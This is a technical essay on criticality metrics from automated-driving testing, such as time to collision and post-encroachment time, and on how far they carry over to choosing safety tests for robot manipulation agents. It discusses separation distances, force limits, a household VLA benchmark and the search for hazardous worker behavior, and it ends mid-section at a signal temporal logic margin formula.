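# Criticality metrics for choosing test scenarios for robots that manipulate objects

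## How criticality metrics are used to test automated driving

A criticality metric measures how dangerous a traffic situation was or is about to become. Engineers of automated driving compute these metrics from the positions and speeds of road users, and use them to choose situations to test, to judge how a vehicle handled a test, and to warn a vehicle on the road that a crash is near. The best-known metric is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles collide if both keep their current speed and direction. Many older metrics come from the 1970s, when traffic researchers studied conflicts between human drivers because crashes alone gave them too few cases to learn from.

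Robots that handle objects need testing too. A manipulation agent is a robot that grasps, moves or uses objects, together with the software that decides its actions. Examples include an arm that packs boxes in a warehouse and a household robot that loads a dishwasher. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into actions. Programmers can write a policy by hand, or a computer can learn it from examples. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot motions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on a real robot. Whether the driving tools could help choose tests for these agents depends on how the tools work and what they assume, which is easiest to see in the traffic situations engineers developed them for.

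### Why road miles are too slow a test

The obvious way to learn whether a vehicle is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, calculated how long that would take. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose that a test fleet drives n miles without a death, and let R be the probability of getting through any one mile without a death. The fleet's operator can then claim the reliability R with confidence C once

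n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

At the human death rate and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the lower bound because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

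The required mileage depends heavily on which harm one counts. Reported injuries are about seventy times as frequent as deaths, so by the same formula about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind, from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, relied on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which follows from the binomial distribution. Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation only for cases with more than 30 expected failures. A larger fleet would cover the required miles proportionally faster, but the purpose of the test is to learn about safety before a large fleet is on the road.

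Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) conclude in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that testing by distance driven is not economically acceptable for highly automated vehicles. They propose varying the situations deliberately, so that testers spend their effort on situations they have chosen rather than on those that happen to occur on the road.

### From scenes to runnable tests

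In this approach, a scene is the state of the surroundings at one instant, including the road, the moving objects and the relations between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, together with its actors and events. Ulbrich and colleagues proposed these definitions in 2015, and the safety standard ISO 21448 has since adopted them in slightly different words (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025, *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*). A scene can be described exhaustively only in a simulated world, as the original definition notes and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) repeats. On a real road the description is incomplete, uncertain and dependent on the observer, so every number computed from it is uncertain too.

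Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail in scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, which experts can discuss. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value. *SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical language for modeling scenarios, gives an example in which the functional scenario is a car turning right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street. In the logical scenario, the lane is 2.5 to 3.5 m wide, the car drives at 1.0 to 2.0 m/s and the bicycle at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. One concrete scenario has a 3.0 m lane, a car at 1.3 m/s and a bicycle at 1.0 m/s.

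Translating a scenario from words into parameters takes some care. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck through a curve on a motorway, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. Engineers can assign a probability distribution to each parameter's range and can link parameters to one another, for example by making lane width depend on the radius of the curve. Only the concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a test track, and it becomes a test case once someone adds the vehicle's expected behavior.

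Both steps leave out some scenarios. Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario always covers less than the functional scenario behind it, because nobody can list all the relevant parameters. At the second step, continuous parameter ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so only some can be tested. A simple approach is to test every point on a grid over the ranges. According to *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), this is resource-intensive, and earlier work by Mori and colleagues showed that it can miss scenarios more critical than any on the grid. A criticality metric can help by steering the choice of values towards the dangerous part of the range.

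Neurohr and colleagues point out that "concrete scenario" can mean either a complete scene-by-scene record of what happened or only a starting scene plus models of how the other actors behave. Testers need the second meaning, because the behavior of the vehicle under test affects what follows. Two vehicles given the same concrete scenario can therefore produce different sequences of scenes, and one may crash where the other does not. A fourth level, the abstract scenario, has also come into use. It sits between the functional and logical levels and states formal constraints on the events without listing parameter ranges.

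The operational design domain (ODD) limits which scenarios need testing. It is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic. A manufacturer who restricts a system to motorways in dry weather removes many scenarios from the test program. Zhang and colleagues describe scenarios as test cases within an ODD, and they apply the distinction between words and parameters to the ODD itself. "A particular highway in Stockholm in sunny weather" is a functional ODD, while a logical ODD would give the corresponding parameters in a form that software can check to detect when the vehicle leaves its domain. They know of no method that defines an ODD completely. Without a complete definition, it can be unclear after a crash whether the system failed inside its domain or had already left it.

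### Three metrics and a worked example

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews several dozen metrics and puts them into a common notation. It defines criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". A criticality metric is a function κ that assigns a value κ(S, t) to a scene S at time t, on a chosen numerical scale that may include plus and minus infinity. This is a scene-level metric, while a scenario-level metric looks back over the whole sequence. An analyst can always turn a scene-level metric into a scenario-level one, for instance by taking its lowest value over time, but cannot do the reverse. "Metric" here means a measure, as in engineering, rather than a mathematical distance between two points. Most metrics capture only some aspects of criticality, such as distance, time or the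 braking required. Traffic researchers call these surrogate safety measures because they stand in for accidents, which are too rare to count.

Time to collision (TTC) needs a motion model, which predicts where each actor will be s seconds from now. If p₁ and p₂ are the positions of two actors, then

TTC(t) = the smallest s ≥ 0 for which p₁(t + s) = p₂(t + s), or infinity if there is none.

For one car behind another, both at constant speed, this reduces to the gap d divided by the closing speed:

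TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂) if v₁ > v₂, and infinity otherwise.

If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 m every second, so the time to collision is 3 s. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenarios, classifies each run by its lowest time to collision, with thresholds of 0.5 s for an unsafe run and 1.0 s for a near miss. The example would count as safe if the rear driver braked immediately.

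Required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking with which the rear car still avoids the collision. If the car in front keeps its speed, the rear car has to lose its excess speed within the gap:

required deceleration = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d).

In the example this is 10² / 60, or about 1.7 m/s². At that rate the rear car takes 6 s to slow to 10 m/s and covers 90 m, while the front car covers 60 m, so the 30 m gap closes exactly as the speeds match. Drivers want some distance left over, so a variant called deceleration to safety time reduces the gap by the distance the front car travels in a chosen time. If that time is one second, the usable gap in the example is 20 m and the required braking rises to 2.5 m/s².

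Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to paths that cross. The analyst marks the area where the paths overlap and measures how long it stays empty between the two road users:

PET = (time at which the second actor enters the area) − (time at which the first actor leaves it).

If a car clears the crossing area at 4.0 s and a cyclist enters it at 5.2 s, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 s.

The three formulas differ in what they assume about how the cars will move. The short formula for time to collision assumes that both cars hold their speed. Required deceleration assumes that the rear driver brakes immediately and evenly and, in the form above, that the front car holds its speed. Post-encroachment time requires no prediction because it uses two recorded moments, but this also means it can't be calculated until the encounter is over. If the front car in the example brakes gently, at 1 m/s²,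 the short formula still gives 3 s, although contact would now come after about 2.6 s, and the braking required of the rear car rises from 1.7 to 2.7 m/s².

Time to collision has more serious problems at intersections. Two cars on crossing paths may miss each other by half a second. A model that treats them as points moving at constant speed predicts no contact, so the time to collision is infinite throughout, even though an observer would call it a near miss. Westhofen and colleagues note that modeling the cars as areas, or predicting several possible trajectories for each, partly fixes this, but they still advise against relying on time to collision alone at urban intersections. Newer work also replaces the fixed motion model with a learned one. For example, *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives a risk score from the spacing that vehicles normally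 keep in a given context. The three classic measures remain in wide use, and *Ozone* (2026), a proposal for a common platform for transportation research, lists them all among its standard metrics.

### Why a metric that suits one use can fail at another

Engineers use criticality metrics in at least four ways: to filter recorded driving data for dangerous moments, to guide a search algorithm that varies a scenario's parameters to make the metric worse, to judge tests, and to let a vehicle monitor its own situation at run time. Westhofen and colleagues set out what each use requires, partly in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly critical situations that the metric flags, and specificity is the share of uncritical situations that it does not flag. A metric that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. The table summarizes their requirements,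 which they present as expert hypotheses open to debate.

| Use | Form of the result | Tolerance for missed dangers | Tolerance for false alarms | Need to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering recorded data | Critical or not, by a threshold | Low | High | None, since the outcome is on record |
| Guiding a search | Graded, so that an algorithm can compare cases | Low | Medium | None, if the simulation runs to the end |
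| Judging a test | Critical or not, or graded, against a target value | Low | Medium | Only if the judgment falls during the run |
| Warning at run time | Critical or not, and fast enough to act on | Low | Medium | Several possible futures, for at least as long as an emergency maneuver takes |

Post-encroachment time can sort recordings from an intersection very well, but it is useless as a warning. A record of whether an accident happened can determine the result of a test, but it cannot guide a search algorithm, because every run without a crash scores the same. Sudden jumps in a metric also make search harder. If a slight turn of the steering wheel removes the predicted collision, a metric based on time to collision jumps to infinity while the danger has hardly changed, and the algorithm may search in the wrong direction.

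The same metric can require different thresholds for different uses. Time to brake is the time left before braking can no longer prevent a collision. Westhofen and colleagues cite a study in which an automated vehicle could choose braking as its emergency maneuver only if the time to brake was at least 0.4 s. They warn that using the same threshold to filter a large database could miss too many critical situations.

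One proposed way to choose a metric systematically is a suitability analysis. An engineer lists the properties that the application requires, ranks them by importance, and assesses every available metric against them. The engineer then goes through the requirements in that order, striking out the metrics that fail each one. If no metric is left, the engineer has to relax the requirements, look for more metrics or accept that none is suitable.

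Westhofen and colleagues demonstrate their selection procedure on an automated car that turns left across oncoming traffic, using a search for the most critical parameter values. They begin with 43 metrics. They remove three that measure danger to pedestrians, six that are meant for car following or highways, and eight, including time to collision, that depend on a predicted collision that may never appear in a left turn. They then remove metrics with only a yes-or-no result, since the search needs to rank scenarios, and others whose validity they doubt. Fourteen remain, including post-encroachment time and required deceleration. Keeping required deceleration is questionable, because with a simple motion model it is zero whenever the model predicts no collision, which looks much like the defect that ruled out time to collision. The procedure depends on the quality of the judgments that go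 into it, and Westhofen and colleagues say they found no published evidence for many properties. On their companion website, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, they therefore call a detailed analysis mandatory for each practical application.

### What criticality does not measure

Engineers measure more than the criticality of test scenarios, because a dangerous scenario is not always a useful test and a set of them does not always make a good test program. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six properties that engineers measure: criticality, exposure, coverage, diversity, complexity and completeness. It treats the severity of the outcome separately.

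Criticality is most easily confused with severity. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the urgency of a conflict (criticality) from its impact if nobody averts it (severity). In the earlier example, a gap of 30 m closing at 10 m/s and a gap of 60 m closing at 20 m/s both give a time to collision of 3 s. If the two cars are equally heavy, a crash changes the speed of each by half the closing speed, which is 5 m/s in the first case and 10 m/s in the second. Westhofen and colleagues quote a model by Joksch in which the probability of a death is roughly (Δv / 31.74 m/s)⁴, where Δv is this change in speed. The probability is about 0.06% for the first crash and 1% for the second, which is sixteen times higher for the same time to collision.

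The literature does not consistently separate criticality from severity. Westhofen and colleagues define criticality in terms of risk, which ordinarily includes how bad the harm would be, and de Gelder and colleagues themselves list metrics based on crash energy under criticality. *CCFM* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, combines the share of runs that end in a collision with the average speed at impact into a "Criticality Score". Two criticality scores may therefore rank the same scenarios differently if only one includes impact speed.

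Exposure is how often a scenario occurs in real use. The functional safety standard ISO 26262 sorts it into classes from very low to high probability, each differing from the next by about a factor of ten. With enough driving data, researchers can instead estimate the expected number of encounters per hour for a type of scenario, such as another car cutting in. One exact combination of speeds and distances has zero probability because these quantities are continuous, so researchers estimate a probability density for it. Highly critical scenarios can be rare. A test program made up of the most critical ones may consist largely of events that a driver meets once in a lifetime, and the share of crashes in it does not estimate the share on the road.

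Coverage and diversity describe sets of scenarios. Coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios, conditions or hazards that the tests have exercised, and researchers have proposed several conflicting ways to compute it. Diversity is how much the scenarios in a set differ from one another. A thousand cut-ins that differ by a few centimeters may all be highly critical, but the tester learns little from them after the first few.

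Complexity is how challenging a scenario is for a driver or an automated system, for instance because there are many road users or their behavior is unpredictable. A complex scenario is not necessarily critical, as when everybody in a crowded square moves at walking pace, and a simple one can be critical, such as an empty road with a stopped truck around the bend. Completeness is whether the scenario description includes everything that matters for the system under test. For example, the description may need to include the color of the car in front if the system has cameras, since they may react to it, but can omit the color for a system without cameras.

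The procedure that de Gelder and colleagues describe, developed in the European project SUNRISE, uses these properties at different stages. Criticality and complexity help select test cases. Criticality also helps decide where to run a test, because a very dangerous test is better run in a simulator than on a test track. Exposure later serves as a weight in the argument that the vehicle is safe, and coverage helps show whether the tests have included all the relevant conditions.

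### Scenario catalogs

A scenario catalog is an organized collection of scenarios from which testers draw. Engineers extract some scenarios from recorded traffic and write others from what they know, such as the requirements that the vehicle has to meet. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, takes concrete scenarios from recordings of motorway traffic and arranges them according to UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping systems. A shared file format lets different simulators read the same scenarios, but de Gelder and colleagues note that a valid file can still describe two vehicles driving straight through each other. The choice of metric affects which scenarios a catalog contains. Engineers who filter highway recordings for a short time to collision will gather many cases of one car closing in on another, and Westhofen and colleagues think it unlikely that such a catalog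 contains every critical scenario. They recommend running several metrics over the same recordings.

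## The case for carrying over distance and time measures

A robot arm moving toward a worker, like a car approaching another car, needs time and room to stop. The strongest argument for applying driving measures to robots that manipulate objects is that engineers of industrial robots already use similar ones. They use the speeds of the robot and the person, along with the robot's stopping time, to calculate how far apart the two must stay, and an international standard sets out the calculation.

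### The protective separation distance

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences. In a cell without a fence, engineers can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how far away people are and the robot slows or stops as they approach. According to *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, the aim is to prevent a moving robot from touching a person nearby. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) examines, a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot moves at normal speed while both are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field.

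The necessary distance follows from what happens between detection and standstill. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at speed v_h while the robot moves towards the person at speed v_r. The robot system takes a time T_r to respond and a further time T_s to stop. The person keeps walking throughout and covers v_h(T_r + T_s). The robot covers v_r T_r before it begins to brake, and a distance B while braking. Engineers then add two allowances. The intrusion distance C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's detection boundary before the sensor registers it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The sum is the protective separation distance:

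S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s while a robot moves at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to respond and another 0.3 s to stop, and it travels 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. The person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 s. These three distances and the two allowances, which total 0.2 m, add up to an S of 1.09 m.

The person's walking accounts for more than half of that distance, so stopping the robot sooner shortens it most. If this robot moved at 0.5 m/s and braked equally hard, it would stop in 0.15 s over about 0.04 m, and S would fall by 0.40 m to 0.69 m. Of that reduction, 0.24 m comes from the person having less time to approach.

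Subtracting S from the actual distance gives a safety margin, which is negative when the worker is closer than S. A worker 1.5 m away leaves a margin of 0.41 m, and a worker 0.9 m away leaves −0.19 m. Engineers use the formula mainly to control robots, so treating the margin as a criticality metric is an inference. The margin resembles the required deceleration of a car, since both depend on how well the machine can brake, but the robot formula also assumes that the person keeps walking towards the danger.

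Robotics researchers have used separation to evaluate systems as well as to control them. Marvel (2013), in *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces*, proposed grading a failure by how much the safety regions around the robot and the obstacle overlap, as a percentage of volume. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) reports the total time that a robot spends closer to a person than S allows. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* describes a counterpart to testing from a scenario catalog, a protocol that uses a high-speed camera to check whether the system prevents collisions in a systematically chosen set of hazardous situations.

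### What the standard requires, and where

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the formula in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. In February 2025, it moved most of that specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025). The previous edition, from 2011, listed speed and separation monitoring without detailed instructions. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) notes that the calculation is now in a normative annex. It is therefore binding on anyone who uses this method and claims to follow the standard.

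The standard applies to workplaces and excludes consumer products for household use. ISO (2016) also limited the earlier specification to industrial robots, but added that its safety principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics". A maker of household robots can therefore use the formula, though this standard does not require it.

Some inputs to the separation distance are harder to obtain for newer robots. A humanoid may fall over if it locks its joints to stop. Its stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases the separation distance on the slowest stops measured and does not present the result as certified. The person's motion is also uncertain. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*,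 object that the usual calculation assumes a constant human velocity, which causes unnecessary stops. They use the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance that would occur during a worst-case stop. The short formula for time to collision also assumes constant velocity, so in traffic it misjudges a car ahead that has begun to brake.

### Time to contact

Separation rules can also be too cautious when two people's worth of work happens in one small space, such as when a person and a robot fill the same tray. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and Alenyà (2023), in *Time to Contact for Robot Safety Stop in Close Collaborative Tasks*, replace the distance with time to contact, which they adapt from the time to collision used for cars. They represent the robot's gripper and the person's hand as spheres that move at constant velocity. If p is the position of one sphere relative to the other,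 w is their relative velocity and R is the sum of their radii, the spheres touch when |p + wt| = R. Squaring both sides gives

(w·w)t² + 2(p·w)t + (p·p − R²) = 0.

The time to contact is the smallest positive solution. If no positive solution exists, the spheres will miss each other. The robot stops when the time to contact falls to a threshold, which Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues set equal to the total braking time, T_b.

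They compared this rule with a simplified separation distance, S = (v_h + v_r)T_b. When hand and robot approach head-on, the two rules are nearly identical, because a gap smaller than (v_h + v_r)T_b closes in less than T_b. They differ in other directions because the simplified distance adds the two speeds even when one party is moving away. In simulations with a thousand randomly chosen hand speeds per case, the time-to-contact rule let the robot move for longer before it stopped, by 6% in the head-on case, 111% when the robot followed the hand and 803% when the hand followed the robot. The final distance between hand and robot was 8%, 49% and 52% smaller in the same three cases. With a real robot and a simulated person, the robot also got closer to its target before stopping, by 23% and 32% on average in the two cases where one followed the other.

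Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the method greatly improves productivity while slightly compromising safety. The safety claim is doubtful because they compare a percentage of time with a percentage of distance, which does not show how much risk the robot has added. They also recorded no collisions, but they ended each simulation when the stop was triggered, so any collision during braking would have been missed.

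A calculation with speeds from their range shows why braking matters. Suppose a hand moving at 0.4 m/s follows a robot moving at 0.2 m/s, and T_b is 0.5 s. The separation rule triggers braking at a gap of 0.3 m, and a time-to-contact threshold of T_b triggers it at 0.1 m. If the robot starts braking at 0.1 m and slows evenly over the half second while the hand keeps its speed, the hand reaches the robot after about 0.37 s, while the robot is still moving. Braking makes contact come sooner because the robot was moving away from the hand. The touch might well be harmless at these speeds, but a threshold equal to the braking time does not guarantee that the robot will stop before contact.

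### A household benchmark with speed and distance

Measures of approach can also reveal differences that a count of collisions misses. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether robots move more carefully past a baby than past a trash bin. Its 625 simulated kitchen scenarios combine five layouts, seven routes and 18 obstacles, leaving out one obstacle on one route because a person is already the goal there. Six obstacles are living, such as a child or a dog, six are fragile, such as a vase, and six are robust, such as a cardboard box. Within each combination of layout and route, only the obstacle changes, so a difference in motion cannot come from a narrower passage or a sharper turn.

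One of the measured features is v/d, the robot's speed divided by its distance from the obstacle's surface. For a robot heading straight at a stationary obstacle, this is the inverse of the time to contact. At 0.5 m/s and 1 m, v/d is 0.5 per second and the time to contact is 2 s. This connection is an inference, since Bae and colleagues do not describe the feature this way. It does not hold for a robot driving past an obstacle, which has a high v/d at its closest point even if it will never touch the obstacle. That can be an advantage near a child, who may step sideways into the robot's path.

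Bae and colleagues measure the smallest clearance, along with the mean and maximum of v/d, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) within 1.25 m of the obstacle. For each of these seven features, they check whether the robot was most cautious near living obstacles, less so near fragile ones and least near robust ones. The resulting score runs from −1 if that order is completely reversed to 1 if it holds completely. A robot that ignores the type of obstacle should score 0 on average.

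| How the policy produces motion | Successful runs without a collision | Caution score |
|---|---|---|
| A VLA outputs motions directly | 40.6–57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |
| A vision-language model picks waypoints marked on an image | 77.8–89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
| A vision-language model writes a program that sets clearance and speed | 94.9–99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |

The scores in the first row rest on only 6 of the 35 combinations of layout and route, because the score uses only combinations that every policy in a group completed without a collision. The number of collisions among the VLAs is a more reliable result. In the third row, almost every successful run avoided collisions, so a tester who only counted collisions would have found these policies almost equally safe, but their caution scores varied widely.

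A model could score low even when it was able to give suitable clearances and speeds. When Bae and colleagues asked one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, only for these values, its answers scored 0.98. When it wrote the whole program, the values in the program scored 0.45 and the robot's motion 0.38. Asking for the values separately raised their score to 0.97 but the motion score only to 0.39, because the slow zone around each obstacle was so small that the robot, keeping its clearance, never entered it. When the model chose the slow zone after the clearance, the motion score rose to 0.58, but the share of all tasks completed without a collision fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. A test of the model's answers would have missed the fault in the slow zone, which appeared only in the distances and speeds of the executed motion.

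Warnings did little to help the VLA that Bae and colleagues examined further. It completed 38.7% of tasks without a collision when given only the task, and 34.7% when also told to avoid the named obstacle, slow down and keep its distance. In a separate experiment, where another model chose among several sampled motions, collision-free successes rose from 37.9% to 44.6%, but the caution score fell from −0.059 to −0.204.

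The caution score uses only the order of the values, so a robot that always passed babies at 11 cm, vases at 10 cm and boxes at 9 cm would get full marks for clearance. A safety test also needs an absolute limit, such as a minimum margin. The benchmark involves driving through a kitchen, but when a robot reaches across a table, any joint of its arm can strike someone.

### Searching for dangerous worker behavior

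Automated driving engineers also use criticality metrics to guide a search for dangerous scenarios. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) did the same for a robot cell in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*. They note that such testing had mainly been used for vehicles and aerospace systems until then. Their search varies the worker's behavior while keeping the robot's program fixed.

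The simulated worker fetches a part from a storage station and puts it in front of a robot arm. The arm processes the part and loads it onto a driverless cart, which takes it away. The worker can take four actions: walk to the other station, pick up a part, wait, or put down a part. One cycle consists of six actions, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Each sequence also has three continuous parameters: the worker's walking speed and the two coordinates at which the part lands on the table. With only five values for each parameter, there would be 512,000 behaviors to simulate.

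Most of these sequences are impossible, since a worker cannot put down a part before picking it up. Huck and colleagues describe the workflow as a set of states with permitted transitions and discard every sequence that contains a forbidden transition, which leaves 266. They then count the errors that separate each remaining sequence from the intended one. An error can be an added action, a missing action, a substituted action or a swap of two adjacent actions. They simulate the sequences with the fewest errors first, assuming that workers are more likely to make a few mistakes than many.

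A risk metric r then scores every step of the simulation. With v_R for the robot's speed, d for its distance from the worker, F_c for the estimated collision force and F_max for the force limit of the body region that it hits, the metric has three cases:

- r = 0 if v_R is below a critical speed, typically 0.25 m/s
- r = e^(−d) if the robot is at least that fast and is not touching the worker
- r = 1 + F_c/F_max if it is at least that fast and is touching the worker

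If d is in meters, a fast robot half a meter away scores 0.61, and the score approaches 1 as the gap closes. A collision at half the permitted force scores 1.5, so any fast contact ranks above any approach without contact. The score of a run is the highest score reached during it. Huck and colleagues counted a behavior as hazardous if it scored above 1.7, which means a collision at more than 70% of the permitted force.

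This guides the search algorithm before any collision has occurred. But the metric ignores direction, so a robot moving quickly away from a worker scores the same as one moving closer. The score also drops abruptly to zero when the robot slows below the critical speed.

The search has two stages. In the first, the simulator runs the feasible sequences with normal walking speed and normal placement of the part. In the second, the search takes the highest-scoring sequences that are not yet hazardous and adjusts their parameters to raise the risk further. It uses the Nelder-Mead method, which requires only the score of each trial, not a formula for how the score changes. Huck and colleagues allowed up to eight steps per sequence and limited the first stage to 60% of the simulation runs.

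The cell had deliberate safety flaws, so that both the robot arm and the cart could hit a worker who departed from the routine. With 500 simulation runs, the search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences over ten repetitions, compared with 26.7 for a random choice of sequences and parameters. A variant that picked sequences at random in proportion to their risk found only 23.7, because it used runs on cases that were unlikely to become hazardous. With 300 runs, the search found no more hazardous sequences than random choice (16.9 against 17.2), although its sequences were closer to the intended routine, with an average of 2.6 errors rather than 3.0. This is probably because 500 runs were enough to try all 266 sequences and leave 234 runs for adjusting parameters, whereas 300 runs covered only 180 sequences and left 120.

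*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020), an earlier study by the same team, used a cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. Each of three versions of the cell had one planted flaw: a scanner field that was too narrow, a robot whose elbow protruded into a maintenance bay, or a missing piece of fence. A virtual person combined five walking motions with six upper-body movements, and a tree search learned which combinations brought the person close to a fast-moving robot. The search found the collisions more often and in fewer attempts than random motions did, but missed some.

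The two studies show that a measure built from distance, speed and force can guide a search in a robot cell. The gain over random choice was about a quarter in the better case of the 2021 study, and in both studies the researchers had planted the flaws. Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find violations but cannot guarantee that none remain. For example, their simple worker model leaves out deviations in the walking path, so the search would miss a hazard that depends on someone taking a shortcut.

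### Handovers and limits on force

A serious objection to any rule based on separation is that a robot has to come close to a person to hand them a cup. Even if the robot in the first example moved so slowly that its own movement and stopping time were negligible, the person could cover 0.16 m during the response time. The allowances add 0.2 m, so the robot would have to stop 0.36 m away. The person could take the cup from the stationary robot, but the robot could not place it in the person's hand. Time to contact does not solve the problem, because it falls to zero in every completed handover, whether the robot arrives gently or hits the person's fingers.

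In industrial safety, the response is to limit the contact itself. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for the body part concerned. An annex to ISO 10218-2 gives such limits for 29 body regions. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the annex is informative, but the main text refers to it and requires force and pressure measurements. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it against something.

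A simple spring model shows why clamping needs separate treatment. If a robot part of effective mass m_R hits a body part of mass m_H and stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is

F = v√(μk), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

As an illustration, suppose the robot part has a mass of 3 kg and the hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 80,000 N/m. The combined mass μ is then 0.5 kg, and a force limit of 200 N permits a speed of 1 m/s. If the hand lies against a table, it cannot move away, so μ rises to the robot part's full 3 kg and the same force limit permits only 0.41 m/s. The permitted speed would be lower still if the motor kept pushing.

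SARA shield, a safety framework for robot manipulation near people, limits the robot's kinetic energy according to the body region at risk and whether the robot could clamp it or only hit it freely. In the example, the robot part may have 1.5 J of kinetic energy when it hits a hand that is free to move but only 0.25 J when it clamps one, because a hand that can move away absorbs only a sixth of the energy. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, engineers typically set a single speed that is safe for the most restrictive collision possible at the workplace, but a system that locates people's body parts can let the robot move faster when all of them are far enough away.

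Distance and time remain useful measures when the robot should not touch anyone, but limits on force or energy should replace them when contact is part of the task. The third case in the risk metric of Huck and colleagues already makes this switch, although the metric would have to stop ranking every fast contact as worse than every near approach. Force and energy measure severity, and time to collision offers no model for such a measure.

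The danger also depends on the object in the gripper. ISO gives the example of a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues, which pose different degrees of danger in the same kind of application. A robot can hand over a hot pan slowly and with very little force and still burn the person who takes it. ISO also wrote the standard for workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, so a household robot that passes a toy to a small child would need contact limits from another source.

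## The case for measuring damage and broken constraints

Distance and time to contact also stop being useful in tasks other than handovers. A robot that loads a dishwasher touches the plates, the rack and the door on purpose, so both measures reach zero whether or not it chips a plate. The alternative is to measure what happens during contact: how hard the robot presses, whether the object it holds tilts or slips, how far it pushes other objects, and what it damages.

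In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against using the collision rate, the share of test scenarios in which a collision occurs. This metric treats any unwanted contact with an object other than the target as a collision, yet a robot may touch the table while picking up a cup, press on a mattress to retrieve something from a bed, or push objects aside to reach the one behind them. It also doesn't record the consequences of a contact. They would instead count actions that damage objects, disrupt the surroundings or endanger the robot or a person, whether the cause is a collision, a poor grasp or an unsafe motion. A mug that slips out of the gripper would then count, although the robot has not collided with anything.

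Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of contact in *SafeVLA-Bench*. They report whether the arm touched the furniture at all, but exclude this check from their safety scores because nearly every rollout fails it in contact-heavy scenes. The scores instead use limits on force and other quantities.

### Turning a constraint into a margin

A tester can check a limit such as "the contact force is always below 200 N" with a yes or a no, but an algorithm that searches for dangerous scenarios needs a graded result. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, can provide one. Its robustness rules, which Donzé and Maler published in 2010, give each statement a number, which for a limit is the safety margin. The number is positive if the statement holds and negative if it does not.

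If f(t) is the force at time t, the margin at that moment is 200 − f(t). "Always" takes the lowest margin in the whole rollout:

ρ = minimum over t of (200 − f(t)).

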